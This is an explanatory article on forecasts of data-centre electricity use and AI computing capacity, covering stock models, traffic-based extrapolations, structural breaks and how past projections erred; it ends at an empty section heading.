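# Long-Range Forecasts of AI Compute and Data-Centre Electricity Demand and Their Structural Breaks

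## What is forecast, and what counts as a structural break

A data centre is a building, or part of one, that houses servers, data storage and networking equipment, along with the cooling and power supply they need. Forecasters of the industry's growth try to predict its electricity use and its computing capacity, especially that of the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Utilities and governments want electricity forecasts because power plants and transmission lines take years to build. AI analysts want forecasts of computing capacity because it limits how large future models can be and how many people can use them. The forecasts extend from about five to about twenty-five years ahead.

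### Units and current levels

Electricity use over a period is measured in terawatt-hours (TWh), while power draw at a given moment and the capacity to supply it are measured in gigawatts (GW). A constant load of 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh in a year. The conversion is harder for real data centres, which seldom draw all the power they have secured. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), projects that American data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030 in its reference case, the central projection around which its other cases vary. That is an average draw of 74 GW. The report then assumes that data centres use half the capacity of their grid connections, which gives 148 GW of connections. Headlines of 74 GW and 148 GW could therefore be based on the same forecast.

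The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises governments on energy, estimates that data centres worldwide used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. That was about 1.7% of world electricity use, which was 28,600 TWh according to an IEA figure that appears in Changemakr Asia's *Global electricity demand set to accelerate through 2027*. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres in the United States used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of national electricity use.

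The choice of what to include in an estimate of electricity demand can matter more than any modelling assumption. For 2022, Mytton's *Data center energy and AI in 2025* gives separate figures of 240 to 340 TWh for the world's data centres, 260 to 360 TWh for data networks and 100 to 150 TWh for cryptocurrency. Together, the three come to about two and a half times the data-centre figure.

Some of a data centre's electricity goes to cooling and power losses rather than to computing equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead as the facility's total electricity use divided by the use of its computing equipment. Smith and colleagues estimate that the American average was 1.45 in 2024, so for every 100 units that computing equipment used, the overhead was another 45. Their estimate for facilities that serve AI equipment is only 1.145.

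Because AI chips differ in performance, analysts usually measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, named after a processor that Nvidia introduced in 2022. A chip with three times the H100's processing performance counts as three, however much power it draws. A count may leave out old or slow chips, and AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* excludes any that are less than about a quarter as efficient as the H100. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published by the research group Epoch AI in January 2026, puts the world total above 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that this hardware needs more than 10 GW of power.

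AI computing capacity and data-centre electricity use do not grow at the same rate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world stock of AI computing capacity tripled in 2025. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% that year, according to the IEA.

### Service demand times energy per unit

Forecasters reconcile such figures with a simple identity. Service demand is the amount of computing that users ask for, before anyone considers efficiency, and

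electricity use = service demand × energy per unit of service.

The equation is true by definition, but it is useful because it splits a forecast into two parts that people can debate separately. A driver-based forecast derives one or both parts from a driver, a quantity that the forecaster thinks is easier to predict, such as GDP, chip shipments or capital spending. A forecaster who starts from chip shipments uses a stock model, which multiplies the number of units by the power each one draws. One who starts from GDP needs an elasticity, the percentage change in demand that goes with a 1% change in the driver.

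Suppose a country's data centres use 100 TWh a year, service demand grows 25% a year and energy per unit of service falls 20% a year. Next year's use is 100 × 1.25 × 0.80, which is 100 TWh again. After ten years, users receive more than nine times as much computing with the same annual electricity use. If energy per unit instead falls only 12% a year, electricity use is multiplied by 1.25 × 0.88, or 1.10, each year and reaches 259 TWh in year ten. Service demand grows at the same rate in both cases, so a forecaster who tracked only the number of users and what they asked for would have had no warning of the increase.

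In real cases, the split between demand and efficiency depends on what the forecaster counts as a unit of service. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for an AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If tasks had stayed the same, a 50% rise in electricity use would imply about fifteen times as many of them in 2025. But tasks have changed, and video generation, step-by-step reasoning and "agentic" work, in which a model carries out a long job on its own, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. If the unit is instead an H100-equivalent in service, demand tripled and electricity per unit roughly halved. The second figure is approximate because AI-focused data centres do not hold every AI chip, and the stock at the end of a year is not the same as use during it. Either split is legitimate, but combining the efficiency gain from one with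 the demand growth from the other gives the wrong total. Three times the demand at a tenth of the energy per unit would have meant a 70% fall in electricity use.

### Recessions and structural breaks

A structural break is a lasting change in the relation between demand and its drivers, or in the trend growth rate. If energy per unit had been falling 20% a year and the rate slowed permanently to 12%, that would be a structural break, even without a recession. A recession is a temporary fall in economic activity, which may or may not cause a structural break.

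If a recession holds service demand flat for one year on the path that grows 10% a year, energy per unit still falls 12%, so electricity use drops from 100 to 88 TWh instead of rising to 110. The drop would look the same whatever happened in later years.

| What service demand does after the recession | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recession, for comparison | 110 | 121 | 161 | 259 |
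| Catches up fully in year 2 | 88 | 121 | 161 | 259 |
| Resumes 25% growth from the lower base | 88 | 97 | 129 | 207 |
| Grows only 15% a year from then on | 88 | 89 | 92 | 98 |

*Electricity use in TWh, from 100 TWh in year 0, with energy per unit of service falling 12% a year throughout.*

If use catches up fully, the recession is a temporary deviation, and a long-range forecast made beforehand still holds. If growth resumes at its old pace from a lower base, use stays 20% below the old path permanently, which is a break in level. The last row shows a break in the growth rate. This causes by far the largest error in a ten-year forecast, but in year 2 use is only 8 TWh lower than it would be after the break in level. Economists have statistical tests for dating breaks, but the tests need some years of data after the event, which a planner in year 2 doesn't have.

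A break in elasticity is harder to detect. Suppose a forecaster assumes that electricity demand has a GDP elasticity of 0.5, so that 2% economic growth raises demand by 1%. Demand then starts to grow 3% a year while GDP growth stays at 2%. The elasticity may have risen to 1.5, or it may still be 0.5 while something unrelated to income, such as a new technology, adds two percentage points a year. As long as GDP grows steadily, the data fit both explanations equally well. If GDP then falls 2%, the higher elasticity implies a 3% fall in demand, while the other explanation implies a 1% rise. A recession is therefore one of the few events that can show which explanation is right.

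Electricity use by American data centres has already had a break in its growth rate. According to figures that Mytton takes from the 2024 edition of Berkeley Lab's report, they used about 60 TWh a year between 2014 and 2016 and 176 TWh in 2023, which works out at average growth of about 17% a year from 2016.

### Forecasts, conditional projections and scenarios

Strictly speaking, a forecast is a claim about what will happen, while a conditional projection is a claim about what would follow if certain assumptions held, whether or not its author expects them to. Smith and colleagues state that they do not model substantial departures from the current trajectory, whether from technological breakthroughs, changed market conditions, regulation or a shortage of grid power, because quantifying these would require speculation beyond the available data. Their projection of 649 TWh for 2030 is therefore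 conditional on no structural break occurring.

A scenario is a conditional projection whose author chooses assumptions that form a coherent story, usually presented alongside other scenarios. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* contains one scenario that assumes only the policies in force by August 2026, a Stated Policies Scenario, and one in which the world reaches net-zero emissions by 2050. Down To Earth's *COP31* reports that electricity's share of final energy use in 2035 is 28%, 29% and 35% in these scenarios, respectively. The net-zero figure describes what reaching the target would take, so a different outcome would not be a forecasting error by the IEA. The longest projections are similarly conditional. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, projects data-centre electricity use to 2050 under a "Counterfactual Baseline" and a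 "High Electricity Demand" case, according to OK Energy Today's *Data center electricity use on the rise* (2026).

Planners need one number, so they tend to treat the central case as the expected outcome, and agencies do not always discourage this. A conditional projection can still be judged fairly by rerunning it with the actual values of its drivers. In the worked example, a projection of flat use misses badly if efficiency improves by 12% a year instead of the assumed 20%. Rerunning the equation with 12% removes the error, which shows that the assumption was at fault. If an elasticity had changed, the error would remain even with the correct driver values.

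### How to judge accuracy

The simplest measure is percentage error, the forecast minus the outcome, divided by the outcome. It grows with the horizon. In the worked example, the forecast of flat use at 100 TWh is 17% too low after two years and 61% too low after ten, although the mistake about efficiency is the same every year. Percentage errors also treat high and low misses unequally. A peer-reviewed 2015 article put world data-centre use in 2020 at 1,200 TWh. *Data Centre Energy Use* (Kamiya and Coroamă, 2025), a review of the field, cites better-founded studies that put it at around 200 TWh. The error is 500%, whereas a forecast that was six times too low would have an error of only −83%.

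Many studies give a range, which can be checked against the outcome. Berkeley Lab's 2024 edition gave 325 to 580 TWh for American data centres in 2028, which implies growth of 13% to 27% a year after 2023. The outcome could easily fall inside a range that wide. The laboratory found the ends by setting every uncertain parameter to its highest value at once, and then every one to its lowest, a procedure its 2026 edition calls a "stress test". If a forecaster issues many 90% ranges, about nine in ten should contain the outcome. Berkeley Lab's range can't be checked this way because it came without a probability. The range also doesn't account for the market and policy upheavals that Smith and colleagues set aside.

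For future years, the only available evidence about a forecast is how it changes between vintages, the successive dated editions of one study. The 2026 edition's reference case for 2028 is 464 TWh, near the middle of the 2024 range. This is mildly reassuring about the model's stability but is weak evidence about demand in 2028, since both editions share a method. The IEA projected 950 TWh worldwide for 2030 earlier in 2026, and in November Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reported roughly 1,000 TWh under the Stated Policies Scenario. Rounding may account for part of the difference. A run of revisions in the same direction would be more informative, because a forecaster who repeatedly revises upwards has been reacting too slowly to news.

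### The "actual" figure is also an estimate

All these tests need a measured outcome, and data centres seldom have one. Kamiya and Coroamă found that most governments do not collect or publish official statistics on data-centre electricity use, and usually include it in the total for commercial buildings. Exceptions include Ireland, the Netherlands and Finland, whose statistics offices provide data. To estimate global use in 2023, Kamiya and Coroamă compared published studies, added up regional estimates and analysed the accounts of 60 large operators, arriving at 300 to 380 TWh. The studies they rated lowest gave figures from 480 to 2,000 TWh for the same year. Their own range extends about 12% either side of its midpoint, so a five-point difference in accuracy is little reason to prefer one forecast over another.

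US utilities report sales to residential, commercial, industrial and transport customers but don't list data centres separately. To work around this, a Harvard-led team located 403 of the largest "hyperscale" sites, which serve big cloud companies. It multiplied each site's maximum capacity by the hours in a year and by an assumed load, according to Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 terawatts of electricity*. ConsumerAffairs' *Large data centers used nearly 2% of U.S. electricity, Harvard-led study estimates* gives the central estimate as 82 TWh for the year to April 2025, or 68 or 99 TWh under other load assumptions. The team's estimate for the Virginia sites equals about 15% of the state's electricity sales. Dominion Energy, Virginia's largest electricity seller, estimates that data centres bought 28% of what its Virginia subsidiary sold last year, according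 to Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring*. The two percentages are shares of different totals, and the team left out smaller facilities, but the gap gives some idea of how much a careful count can miss.

Estimates of the past also change. Smith and colleagues lowered Berkeley Lab's earlier figures slightly, mainly because their data supplier had cut its count of graphics chips shipped in 2023 and 2024 and they had revised their assumptions about the power servers draw when answering users. Their growth rate for 2024 implies about 168 TWh for 2023, against 176 TWh in the previous edition. A forecast for 2023 could therefore look 4% more or less accurate after the revision, even though actual electricity use was the same.

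Where meters are missing, an agency has to estimate actual electricity demand in much the same way as it projects future demand, so comparing the two will not reveal an error common to both. This weakens the evidence from the IEA's report that the 17% growth of 2025 was in line with its projections. Estimates of computing capacity have the same weakness. Epoch AI builds its totals from company earnings, disclosures, analysts and press reports. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* gives a range of 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents for a single laboratory, Google DeepMind.

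Better American data may be on the way. The EIA began voluntary pilot surveys in three regions in March 2026, and on 27 November it proposed an annual survey of every data centre with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, about 1,400 respondents. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) notes that the proposal does not make clear whether answering would be compulsory. Congress passed a bill on 1 December that would also add computing loads to the EIA's regular survey of utilities, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). The new survey would run in 2027 and cover 2026, so a measured American series could begin with that year. Earlier figures will still come from models, and if the survey total differs from the modelled one, the switch between them will look like a break in level even if demand did not change unusually.

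## Extending past growth in internet traffic and similar proxies

Forecasters without meter readings or server counts can still project data-centre electricity use by proxy extrapolation. They extend the past growth of a quantity that is already tracked and convert the result to electricity, assuming that electricity use will follow the proxy. Internet traffic has been the usual choice, though forecasters have also used the number of computers online or a growth rate from a market report.

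### How the projection works

Four numbers are enough. The forecaster needs the present size of the proxy (P), the electricity that goes with each unit of it (i), the proxy's yearly growth rate (g) and the yearly gain in efficiency (e). Electricity use after n years is then

E = P × (1 + g)ⁿ × i × (1 − e)ⁿ

Forecasters using this method multiply a proxy for service demand, such as internet traffic, by the energy used per unit of that proxy, and assume that each changes at a fixed rate. They seldom measure the energy per unit. They usually divide an existing estimate of total electricity use in a base year by that year's traffic.

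Income, prices and investment do not appear in the formula, so a recession changes the forecast only if the forecaster expects one and lowers g. To include a structural break, the forecaster has to choose a year and change one of the rates from then on.

### Half of the American grid

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills published *Dig more coal—the PCs are coming* in the business magazine Forbes. Their proxy was the number of machines on the internet. In the text reproduced by RMI (2025), an energy research organisation, they counted at least 100 million "nodes" and estimated that these used 290 TWh a year, about 8% of American demand. That is 2,900 kWh per node, or a constant 330 watts. They raised the share to 13% by adding the electricity used by offline computers and in making computers and chips. Huber and Mills thought it reasonable to project that half of the grid would power the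 digital economy within a decade.

Even if total demand had stayed flat, digital use would have had to grow 14% a year to reach the forecast level. They also equated the electricity use of a billion online PCs with total US electricity output, or about 3,600 kWh per PC a year. That is more than their figure for existing nodes, so the estimate left no room for efficiency gains.

Mills had set out the calculation in a longer report for the Greening Earth Society, which a coal-industry association funded, according to RMI's *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*. In a memo, *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999), Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Berkeley Lab replaced Mills's assumptions with measured data and more accurate estimates. Some of his figures were more than ten times too high, and the corrected total for the internet was about one-eighth of his 290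 TWh, or roughly 36 TWh, which was 1% of American electricity use. In a later Berkeley Lab paper, Koomey complained that an "unsuspecting press" kept citing the original claims.

Kamiya and Coroamă report that American data centres were approaching 2% of national electricity use by 2008. Huber and Mills also included PCs and factories in their projection, but it was too high even for that wider scope. All computing worldwide accounted for about 6% of electricity use in 2024, according to Koomey (2026) in *New report out today*.

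Kamiya and Coroamă recall that Koomey and colleagues, partly to counter the Forbes article, published an estimate in 2004 of 136 kWh per gigabyte sent over the internet. In 2011 another group estimated 0.0064 kWh, about 20,000 times less. Improvements in equipment over those seven years explain roughly a factor of ten. The remaining factor of about 2,000 came from differences in method and in what each group counted, and the 2004 figure turned out to be far too high. A forecast that used either value for i would have carried any error in that value into every later year.

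### Andrae and Edler's three cases

*On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology* (Andrae and Edler, 2015), by two researchers at the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, is the best-known projection of this kind. It covered devices, networks and data centres up to 2030. For data centres, the proxy was traffic, both from data centres to users and within and between data centres. The network equipment maker Cisco had forecast traffic within and between data centres to 2018, and Andrae and Edler extended its 23% yearly growth to 2030. They started from total traffic of 1,400 exabytes (EB, each a billion gigabytes) in 2010, using about 0.14 TWh per exabyte.

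| | Best | Expected | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use in 2010 (TWh) | 189 | 196 | 199 |
| Traffic in 2030 (EB) | 80,000 | 107,000 | 156,000 |
| Yearly efficiency gain to 2021 | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Yearly efficiency gain from 2022 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Electricity use in 2030 (TWh) | about 1,140 | 2,967 | nearly 8,000 |

The expected case is easy to reproduce. Traffic grows 76-fold in twenty years, while eleven years of 10% annual efficiency gains and nine years of 5% gains cut the energy per byte to about a fifth. Multiplying 196 TWh by 76.4 and 0.198 gives 2,965 TWh, almost exactly the published figure. Andrae and Edler called the worst case "exorbitant, however not totally unrealistic" and added that the laws of economics would probably prevent it.

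For 2020 their cases ran from 345 to 1,200 TWh. Later estimates were around 200 TWh, so the upper figure was about six times too high and even the best case was about 70% too high. The forecast was already too high when the article appeared. Its expected case had data centres using 397 TWh in 2015, while Kamiya and Coroamă cite a later estimate of 220 TWh for that year from researchers at the telecoms companies Ericsson and Telia.

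Andrae and Edler's traffic forecast was about right. Dividing the assumed efficiency gains out of their 2020 figures gives a nine- or tenfold rise in traffic from 2010. Mytton and Ashtine, in *Sources of data center energy estimates* (2022), put the actual rise over about a decade at 1,000%. Electricity use still ended near 200 TWh, so energy per byte must have fallen by about 20% a year, while Andrae and Edler's best case assumed only 15%.

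Andrae and Edler included one structural break, a cap of 5% a year on efficiency gains from 2022. They expected chips to improve more slowly as Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, ran into physical limits. The cap alone multiplies the expected result for 2030 by 1.6 and the best case by 2.7. Without it, the best case would be about 420 TWh, less than data centres used in 2025. Mytton and Ashtine point out that Andrae and Edler never explained why they chose 5% and that they cited online magazine articles in support of the slowdown.

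### Small errors over fifteen years

In the previous section's worked example, service demand grows 25% a year, efficiency improves 20% a year and electricity use stays at 100 TWh. The table keeps the same demand and true efficiency gains, and shows what a forecaster would project by assuming that efficiency improves more slowly.

| Assumed yearly efficiency gain | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
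| 20% (correct) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 19% | 106 | 113 | 120 |
| 18% | 113 | 128 | 145 |
| 15% | 135 | 183 | 248 |
| 10% | 180 | 325 | 585 |
| 5% | 236 | 558 | 1,317 |

*Projected electricity use in TWh. Actual use is 100 TWh in every year.*

An error of one percentage point makes the forecast 20% too high by year 15, and an error of two points makes it 45% too high. Few people could have told 18% from 20% in advance, since even the true rate is estimated from uncertain totals. The 10% and 5% rows are Andrae and Edler's expected-case and worst-case assumptions before the cap, and the year 10 column comes close to how their projections for 2020 turned out.

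Belkhir and Elmeligi (2018), in *Assessing ICT global emissions footprint*, used an even simpler rule. They started from an estimate of about 250 TWh of data-centre electricity use in 2008 and raised it by 12% a year to 2040, following a market research company's projection. That rate combines demand and efficiency, so there is no way to tell afterwards which of them was wrong. The rule gives 990 TWh for 2020, 3,070 TWh for 2030 and 9,550 TWh for 2040. It also gives 704 TWh for 2017, the year before publication, whereas Aspen Global Change Institute's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020) cites an equipment-based estimate of 205 TWh for 2018.

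Data-centre electricity use was almost flat in the 2010s, and Kamiya and Coroamă estimate that it has since grown 8% to 13% a year. Growth therefore did reach about the 12% rate, but some ten years later than forecast. Growth of 12% a year from 205 TWh in 2018 gives about 800 TWh for 2030, a quarter of Belkhir and Elmeligi's figure.

### Why electricity did not follow traffic

A network's average energy per gigabyte is its total electricity use divided by the total data it carries. Suppose a network uses 10 TWh to carry 100 EB. If it carries 200 EB the next year on the same equipment, it still uses about 10 TWh, so its energy per exabyte halves. A forecaster who kept the old ratio would have projected 20 TWh. Mytton explains in *How much energy do data centers use?* that network equipment behaves much like this because its power draw depends on the number and speed of its ports. He argues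 that the averages are useful for dividing up a known total but not for projecting a future one.

Network traffic can rise while electricity use falls. Koomey and Masanet (2021) compared the two at the Spanish company Telefónica and the American company Cogent. Traffic on their networks had more than tripled since 2016, while electricity use fell 2.4% at Telefónica and 50% at Cogent. Traffic also jumped in 2020 as people began working from home during the pandemic, but Mytton and Ashtine note that network electricity use did not rise with it. The world economy was shrinking at the time, so a forecaster who had used traffic to judge the effect of the recession would have got even its direction wrong.

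These figures are for networks, and traffic is no more firmly linked to electricity use inside data centres. Kamiya and Coroamă argue that a data centre's electricity use depends mainly on how much its servers compute and how much data it stores. Traffic is unrelated to computation and only loosely related to storage. This weak link made projections too high in the 2010s, and it could just as well make them too low, because an AI model can compute for several minutes and then send the user a paragraph of text.

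### Two reviews of the estimates

Mytton and Ashtine reviewed English-language publications from 2007 to 2021 that made original calculations of energy use for all the data centres in a region or the world. They found 46 publications containing 258 estimates, and traced the data behind each estimate for servers, storage, networks, buildings and the market, which gave 676 links between estimates and sources. Only 31% of the sources were peer-reviewed. The market research firm IDC supplied data to 43% of the publications and Cisco to 30%, mostly through private reports or web pages that have since changed. Links were broken for 11% of the sources, and the citations for another 10% were too vague to follow.

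Extrapolations started from the same totals as equipment-based estimates but diverged from them quickly as the horizon lengthened. Mytton and Ashtine also traced the assumption linking electricity use to network traffic through the literature. Corcoran and Andrae used it in 2013, Andrae and Edler adapted their scenarios in 2015, and the Shift Project, a French think tank, built on those in 2019. According to Kamiya and Coroamă, the Shift Project then calculated that an hour of video streaming emits 3.2 kg of carbon dioxide, which was about a hundred times too high, partly because it confused bits with bytes. Newspapers in several countries repeated the figure.

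Mytton and Ashtine mistakenly wrote that, in some scenarios, data centres could reach 51% of world electricity demand by 2030. That figure also covers phones, televisions, networks and manufacturing. In Andrae and Edler's worst case, which is its source, the data-centre share was 13%.

Kamiya and Coroamă graded a larger literature of more than 100 publications since 2014. They dropped a planned fixed scoring scheme because the studies differed too much. Instead, each of them graded every study from "low" to "very high" based on experience, and they settled disagreements by discussion. Every study in the lowest grade was an extrapolation. This finding is partly circular, because the quality of a study's approach was one of the things they graded.

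Across all scenarios, the extrapolations of global data-centre electricity use averaged 790 TWh for 2023, while equipment-based studies averaged 390 TWh and Kamiya and Coroamă's own estimate was 300 to 380 TWh. The extrapolations ranged from under 200 TWh to around 2,000 TWh, so a few were not too high. Peer review offered little protection against poor estimates, since five of the nine peer-reviewed articles with global estimates received one of the two lowest grades.

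They advise modellers not to project more than five years ahead, and they consider extrapolations weak after two or three. The compounding table supports this advice. An error of five percentage points in efficiency puts a projection off by 35% in year 5, which a planner might accept, and by 148% in year 15. They went slightly past the limit themselves. To see where current trends lead, they extended the growth since 2018 from a 2023 baseline to 2030, seven years ahead, and got 600 to 800 TWh.

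### Andrae's revision and the case for the method

Proxy extrapolation needs little data, and readers can check it with a calculator, whereas many equipment-based models depend on shipment data that only subscribers can see. It also filled a gap, because when Masanet and colleagues (2020) published their global estimate, the previous one that others could fully replicate was nearly a decade old. The method is also easy to correct, and Andrae did so.

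Andrae revised his forecasts substantially. According to Kamiya and Coroamă, one of his 2019 papers put data-centre use in 2030 at 974 TWh and another at 1,929 TWh. His 2020 paper, *New perspectives on internet electricity use in 2030*, gave a best case of 366 TWh and an expected case of 974 TWh, the latter a third of the 2015 figure. He still criticised other researchers for overestimating future power savings. When journalists traced some alarming percentages back to him in 2021, he agreed that they were too high, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Episode 3 Anders Andrae Huawei Technologies*.

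Andrae's 974 TWh for 2030 is close to the IEA's recent projections, which are about 945 TWh in *Energy demand from AI* and 950 to 1,000 TWh in the agency's 2026 figures. He also deserves some credit for expecting growth to pick up in the 2020s after years of almost flat use. But his earlier values fit less well. His 299 TWh for 2020 is about a third more than the Ericsson and Telia researchers later estimated, and his 412 TWh for 2025 is 15% below the IEA's 485 TWh. A projection that starts too high and is later too low must match actual use at some point, so being close to another forecast at one date is weak evidence of skill.

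The reasons for the growth differ too. In Andrae's model, electricity use rises when traffic grows faster than efficiency. The IEA's projected growth comes largely from servers built for AI, which his calculation did not represent. The close match looks mostly like coincidence, especially since one of his 2019 papers gave a figure about twice as high. The IEA's figure is also a projection, and actual use in 2030 could be far from both.

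Some analysts still use traffic in their forecasts. Thunder Said Energy's *Internet energy consumption* projects that the internet's energy use will rise from 900 TWh in 2025 to 1,800 TWh in 2030 and 4,000 TWh in 2050. It expects AI, blockchains and traffic to raise use and efficiency gains to offset part of the rise. Its 2025 figure is nearly twice the IEA's, partly because its scope is wider, but both have use roughly doubling by 2030. It attributes only 30 TWh of the 2025 total to AI, which is the bottom of the range that Kamiya and Coroamă give for 2023. If that 30 TWh is too low, the projection starts with too little weight on the fastest-growing part of demand, and the error grows every year.

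## Forecasts built from equipment shipments

Forecasters using a stock model count the servers in use each year, multiply by the average power each one draws, and add cooling and other overhead, so they need no proxy such as internet traffic. Berkeley Lab and the IEA both forecast this way, but their central projections for American data centres in 2030 differ by more than 200 TWh, which is more electricity than those data centres used in 2024.

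### From shipments to electricity use

The calculation starts with shipments, the number of servers that manufacturers deliver each year, which market research firms estimate and sell. Berkeley Lab assumes that a server stays in use for a fixed lifetime of L years and then retires:

retirements this year = shipments L years ago

installed base this year = installed base last year + shipments this year − retirements this year

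The installed base is the sum of the last L years' shipments, where L is the server lifetime in years. If servers last five years and yearly shipments grow 20% a year from 100,000 to 207,000 over that time, the installed base is 744,000. Shortening the lifetime by 20%, to four years, makes the installed base only 13% smaller, because the oldest year's shipments are the smallest.

The installed base responds slowly to a change in purchases. If shipments stay at 207,000 next year while 100,000 servers retire, the base still grows 14%. Shipments would have to halve for growth to stop that year. If they stayed at that lower level the following year, when 120,000 servers retire, the base would start to shrink. A brief drop in server purchases would therefore mainly slow growth in electricity use.

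The next step is power per server. Manufacturers publish a rated power, the most a server can draw. In practice it draws a high operating power while it works and a lower idle power while it waits. The average depends on utilisation, the share of its computing capacity that it uses over the year:

average power = utilisation × operating power + (1 − utilisation) × idle power

A server with eight AI chips might be rated at 10 kW but draw 8 kW when busy and 2 kW when idle. Training a model keeps servers busy about 80% of the time. Inference, which is using a trained model to answer users' requests, may keep them busy only 20% of the time, because operators need enough servers for the busiest hour. If four-fifths of the servers run inference, average utilisation is 32% and average power is 0.32 × 8 + 0.68 × 2, or about 3.9 kW. Idle servers draw more than a third of that power.

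Two more multiplications give the total:

electricity used by equipment = installed base × average power × 8,760 hours

data-centre electricity use = electricity used by equipment × PUE

A thousand of these servers use 34 GWh a year. In a building with a PUE of 1.14, they need 39 GWh from the grid. The forecaster repeats the calculation for each type of server and adds the electricity used by data storage and networking equipment.

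### Berkeley Lab's projection for 2030

Berkeley Lab's 2024 report estimated US data-centre electricity use from 2014 to 2023 and projected it to 2028. The June 2026 update uses the same equations, adds shipment data up to November 2025 and extends the projection to 2030. Smith and colleagues take their server numbers from IDC, which forecasts that yearly shipments will rise from 5.9 million in 2024 to 9.1 million in 2028. Extending those growth rates gives 10.6 million in 2030.

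IDC also counts shipments of accelerators, the chips that do most AI computing. It counted seven million in 2024, of which 73% were graphics processing units (GPUs), mostly Nvidia's. The rest were application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which companies such as Google, Meta and Amazon design for their own use. IDC expects shipments of 19 million accelerators in 2030. Smith and colleagues group these chips into servers and estimate shipments of 1.5 million accelerated servers in 2024 and 4.4 million in 2030. They also count AI servers that have no accelerators but more memory and networking than ordinary machines.

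The reference case comes to 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of forecast American electricity use. It breaks down roughly as follows.

| | Number in use | Average power each | Electricity use in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI servers | nearly 19 million | 2.1 kW | 357 TWh |
| Conventional servers | 29.6 million | 0.26 kW | 68 TWh |
| Storage and networking | | | 52 TWh |
| Cooling, power losses and other overhead | | | 172 TWh |
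| Total | | | 649 TWh |

*Worked back from the server counts, rounded shares and average PUE of 1.36 that Smith and colleagues publish, so the smaller figures are approximate.*

AI servers make up about two-fifths of the machines but use five times as much electricity as all the conventional ones combined. The result therefore depends mostly on the number of AI servers and how heavily they are used, and Smith and colleagues vary both.

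| Case | GPU shipments | ASIC shipments | Accelerator lifetime | AI server idle power | Utilisation in training | Utilisation in inference, 2030 | Electricity use in 2030 | Difference from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 100% | 100% | 5 years | 20% | 80% | 20% | **649 TWh** | |
| Fewer chips | 85% | 85% | 5 years | 20% | 80% | 20% | **578 TWh** | −11% |
| More ASICs | 100% | 115% | 5 years | 20% | 80% | 20% | **664 TWh** | +2% |
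| Shorter lifetime | 100% | 100% | 4 years | 20% | 80% | 20% | **590 TWh** | −9% |
| Higher inference energy | 100% | 100% | 5 years | 30% | 80% | 30% | **782 TWh** | +21% |
| Combined low | 85% | 85% | 4 years | 20% | 75% | 20% | **521 TWh** | −20% |
| Combined high | 100% | 115% | 5.5 years | 30% | 85% | 30% | **843 TWh** | +30% |

*Shipments are relative to the reference case, and idle power is a share of rated power.*

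Cutting accelerator shipments by 15% lowers the total by 11%. Smith and colleagues include this case because IDC has repeatedly lowered its forecasts of units, and because IDC counts every ASIC in the world in its American figures, although Google rents out some of its own in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Another case raises ASIC shipments by 15%, closer to the higher count from Omdia, another market research firm. This adds only 15 TWh, so the whole ASIC forecast must account for about 100 TWh.

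The evidence on chip lifetime is contradictory. Smith and colleagues cite reports that some AI chips last only one to three years, but also a statement from Google that its eight-year-old chips were still fully in use. They hold shipments constant, reasoning that buyers already allow for chip lifetime, so a shorter lifetime lowers their projection. If operators instead bought extra chips to replace those that failed early, much of the 59 TWh reduction would disappear.

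Assumptions about inference affect the estimate most. Raising the example server's idle power from 2 to 3 kW and its inference utilisation from 20% to 30% increases its average power from 3.9 to 5.0 kW, or 28%, the same increase that Smith and colleagues report for AI servers as a whole. Few measurements support either assumption. The 20% figure for idle power comes from tests at Brookhaven National Laboratory, and a hardware architect at a chip company confirmed it. Other industry experts suggested that idle power could reach 50% in commercial AI data centres, whose operators may keep servers in a more active state so that they respond quickly. At 50%, the example server would average 6.0 kW. An increase of that size across all AI servers would raise the national total to about 860 TWh, above the top of the published range.

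The 782 TWh figure may also be slightly high because Smith and colleagues keep the national average PUE the same in every case. The published shares imply that AI servers use about 104 TWh more than in the reference case, yet the total rises by 133 TWh, so the extra AI load appears to carry overhead of about a third. Smith and colleagues estimate only 14% for facilities that house AI equipment, which would bring the total to roughly 767 TWh.

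The combined range of 521 to 843 TWh comes from the same kind of stress test as the 2024 edition's range. It omits cases where GPU shipments exceed IDC's forecast or inference servers are less busy than in the reference case. The 2024 edition also allowed for uncertainty in PUE and in the power that AI servers draw at full load. Smith and colleagues dropped both because they now have measurements or simulations for them. The top of the new range is 1.6 times the bottom six years after the last historical year, compared with 1.8 times after five years in the 2024 edition.

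Grid planners need demand expressed in gigawatts. The reference case's 649,000 GWh in 2030 is an average draw of 74 GW. Smith and colleagues convert this to 148 GW of connections by assuming that data centres use only about 50% of their connection capacity, to allow for backup and maintenance. The same assumption gives 44 GW for 2024, so connections would have to grow by about 17 GW a year. The 50% figure is poorly documented, and at 60% connections in 2030 would be 124 GW.

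The rule also does not work in every case. When inference uses more energy, the same servers run at higher load, so the connections stay at 148 GW and average use rises to 60% of capacity. Converting 782 TWh at 50% use would give 179 GW, about 30 GW more than the servers need.

### Where the economy enters

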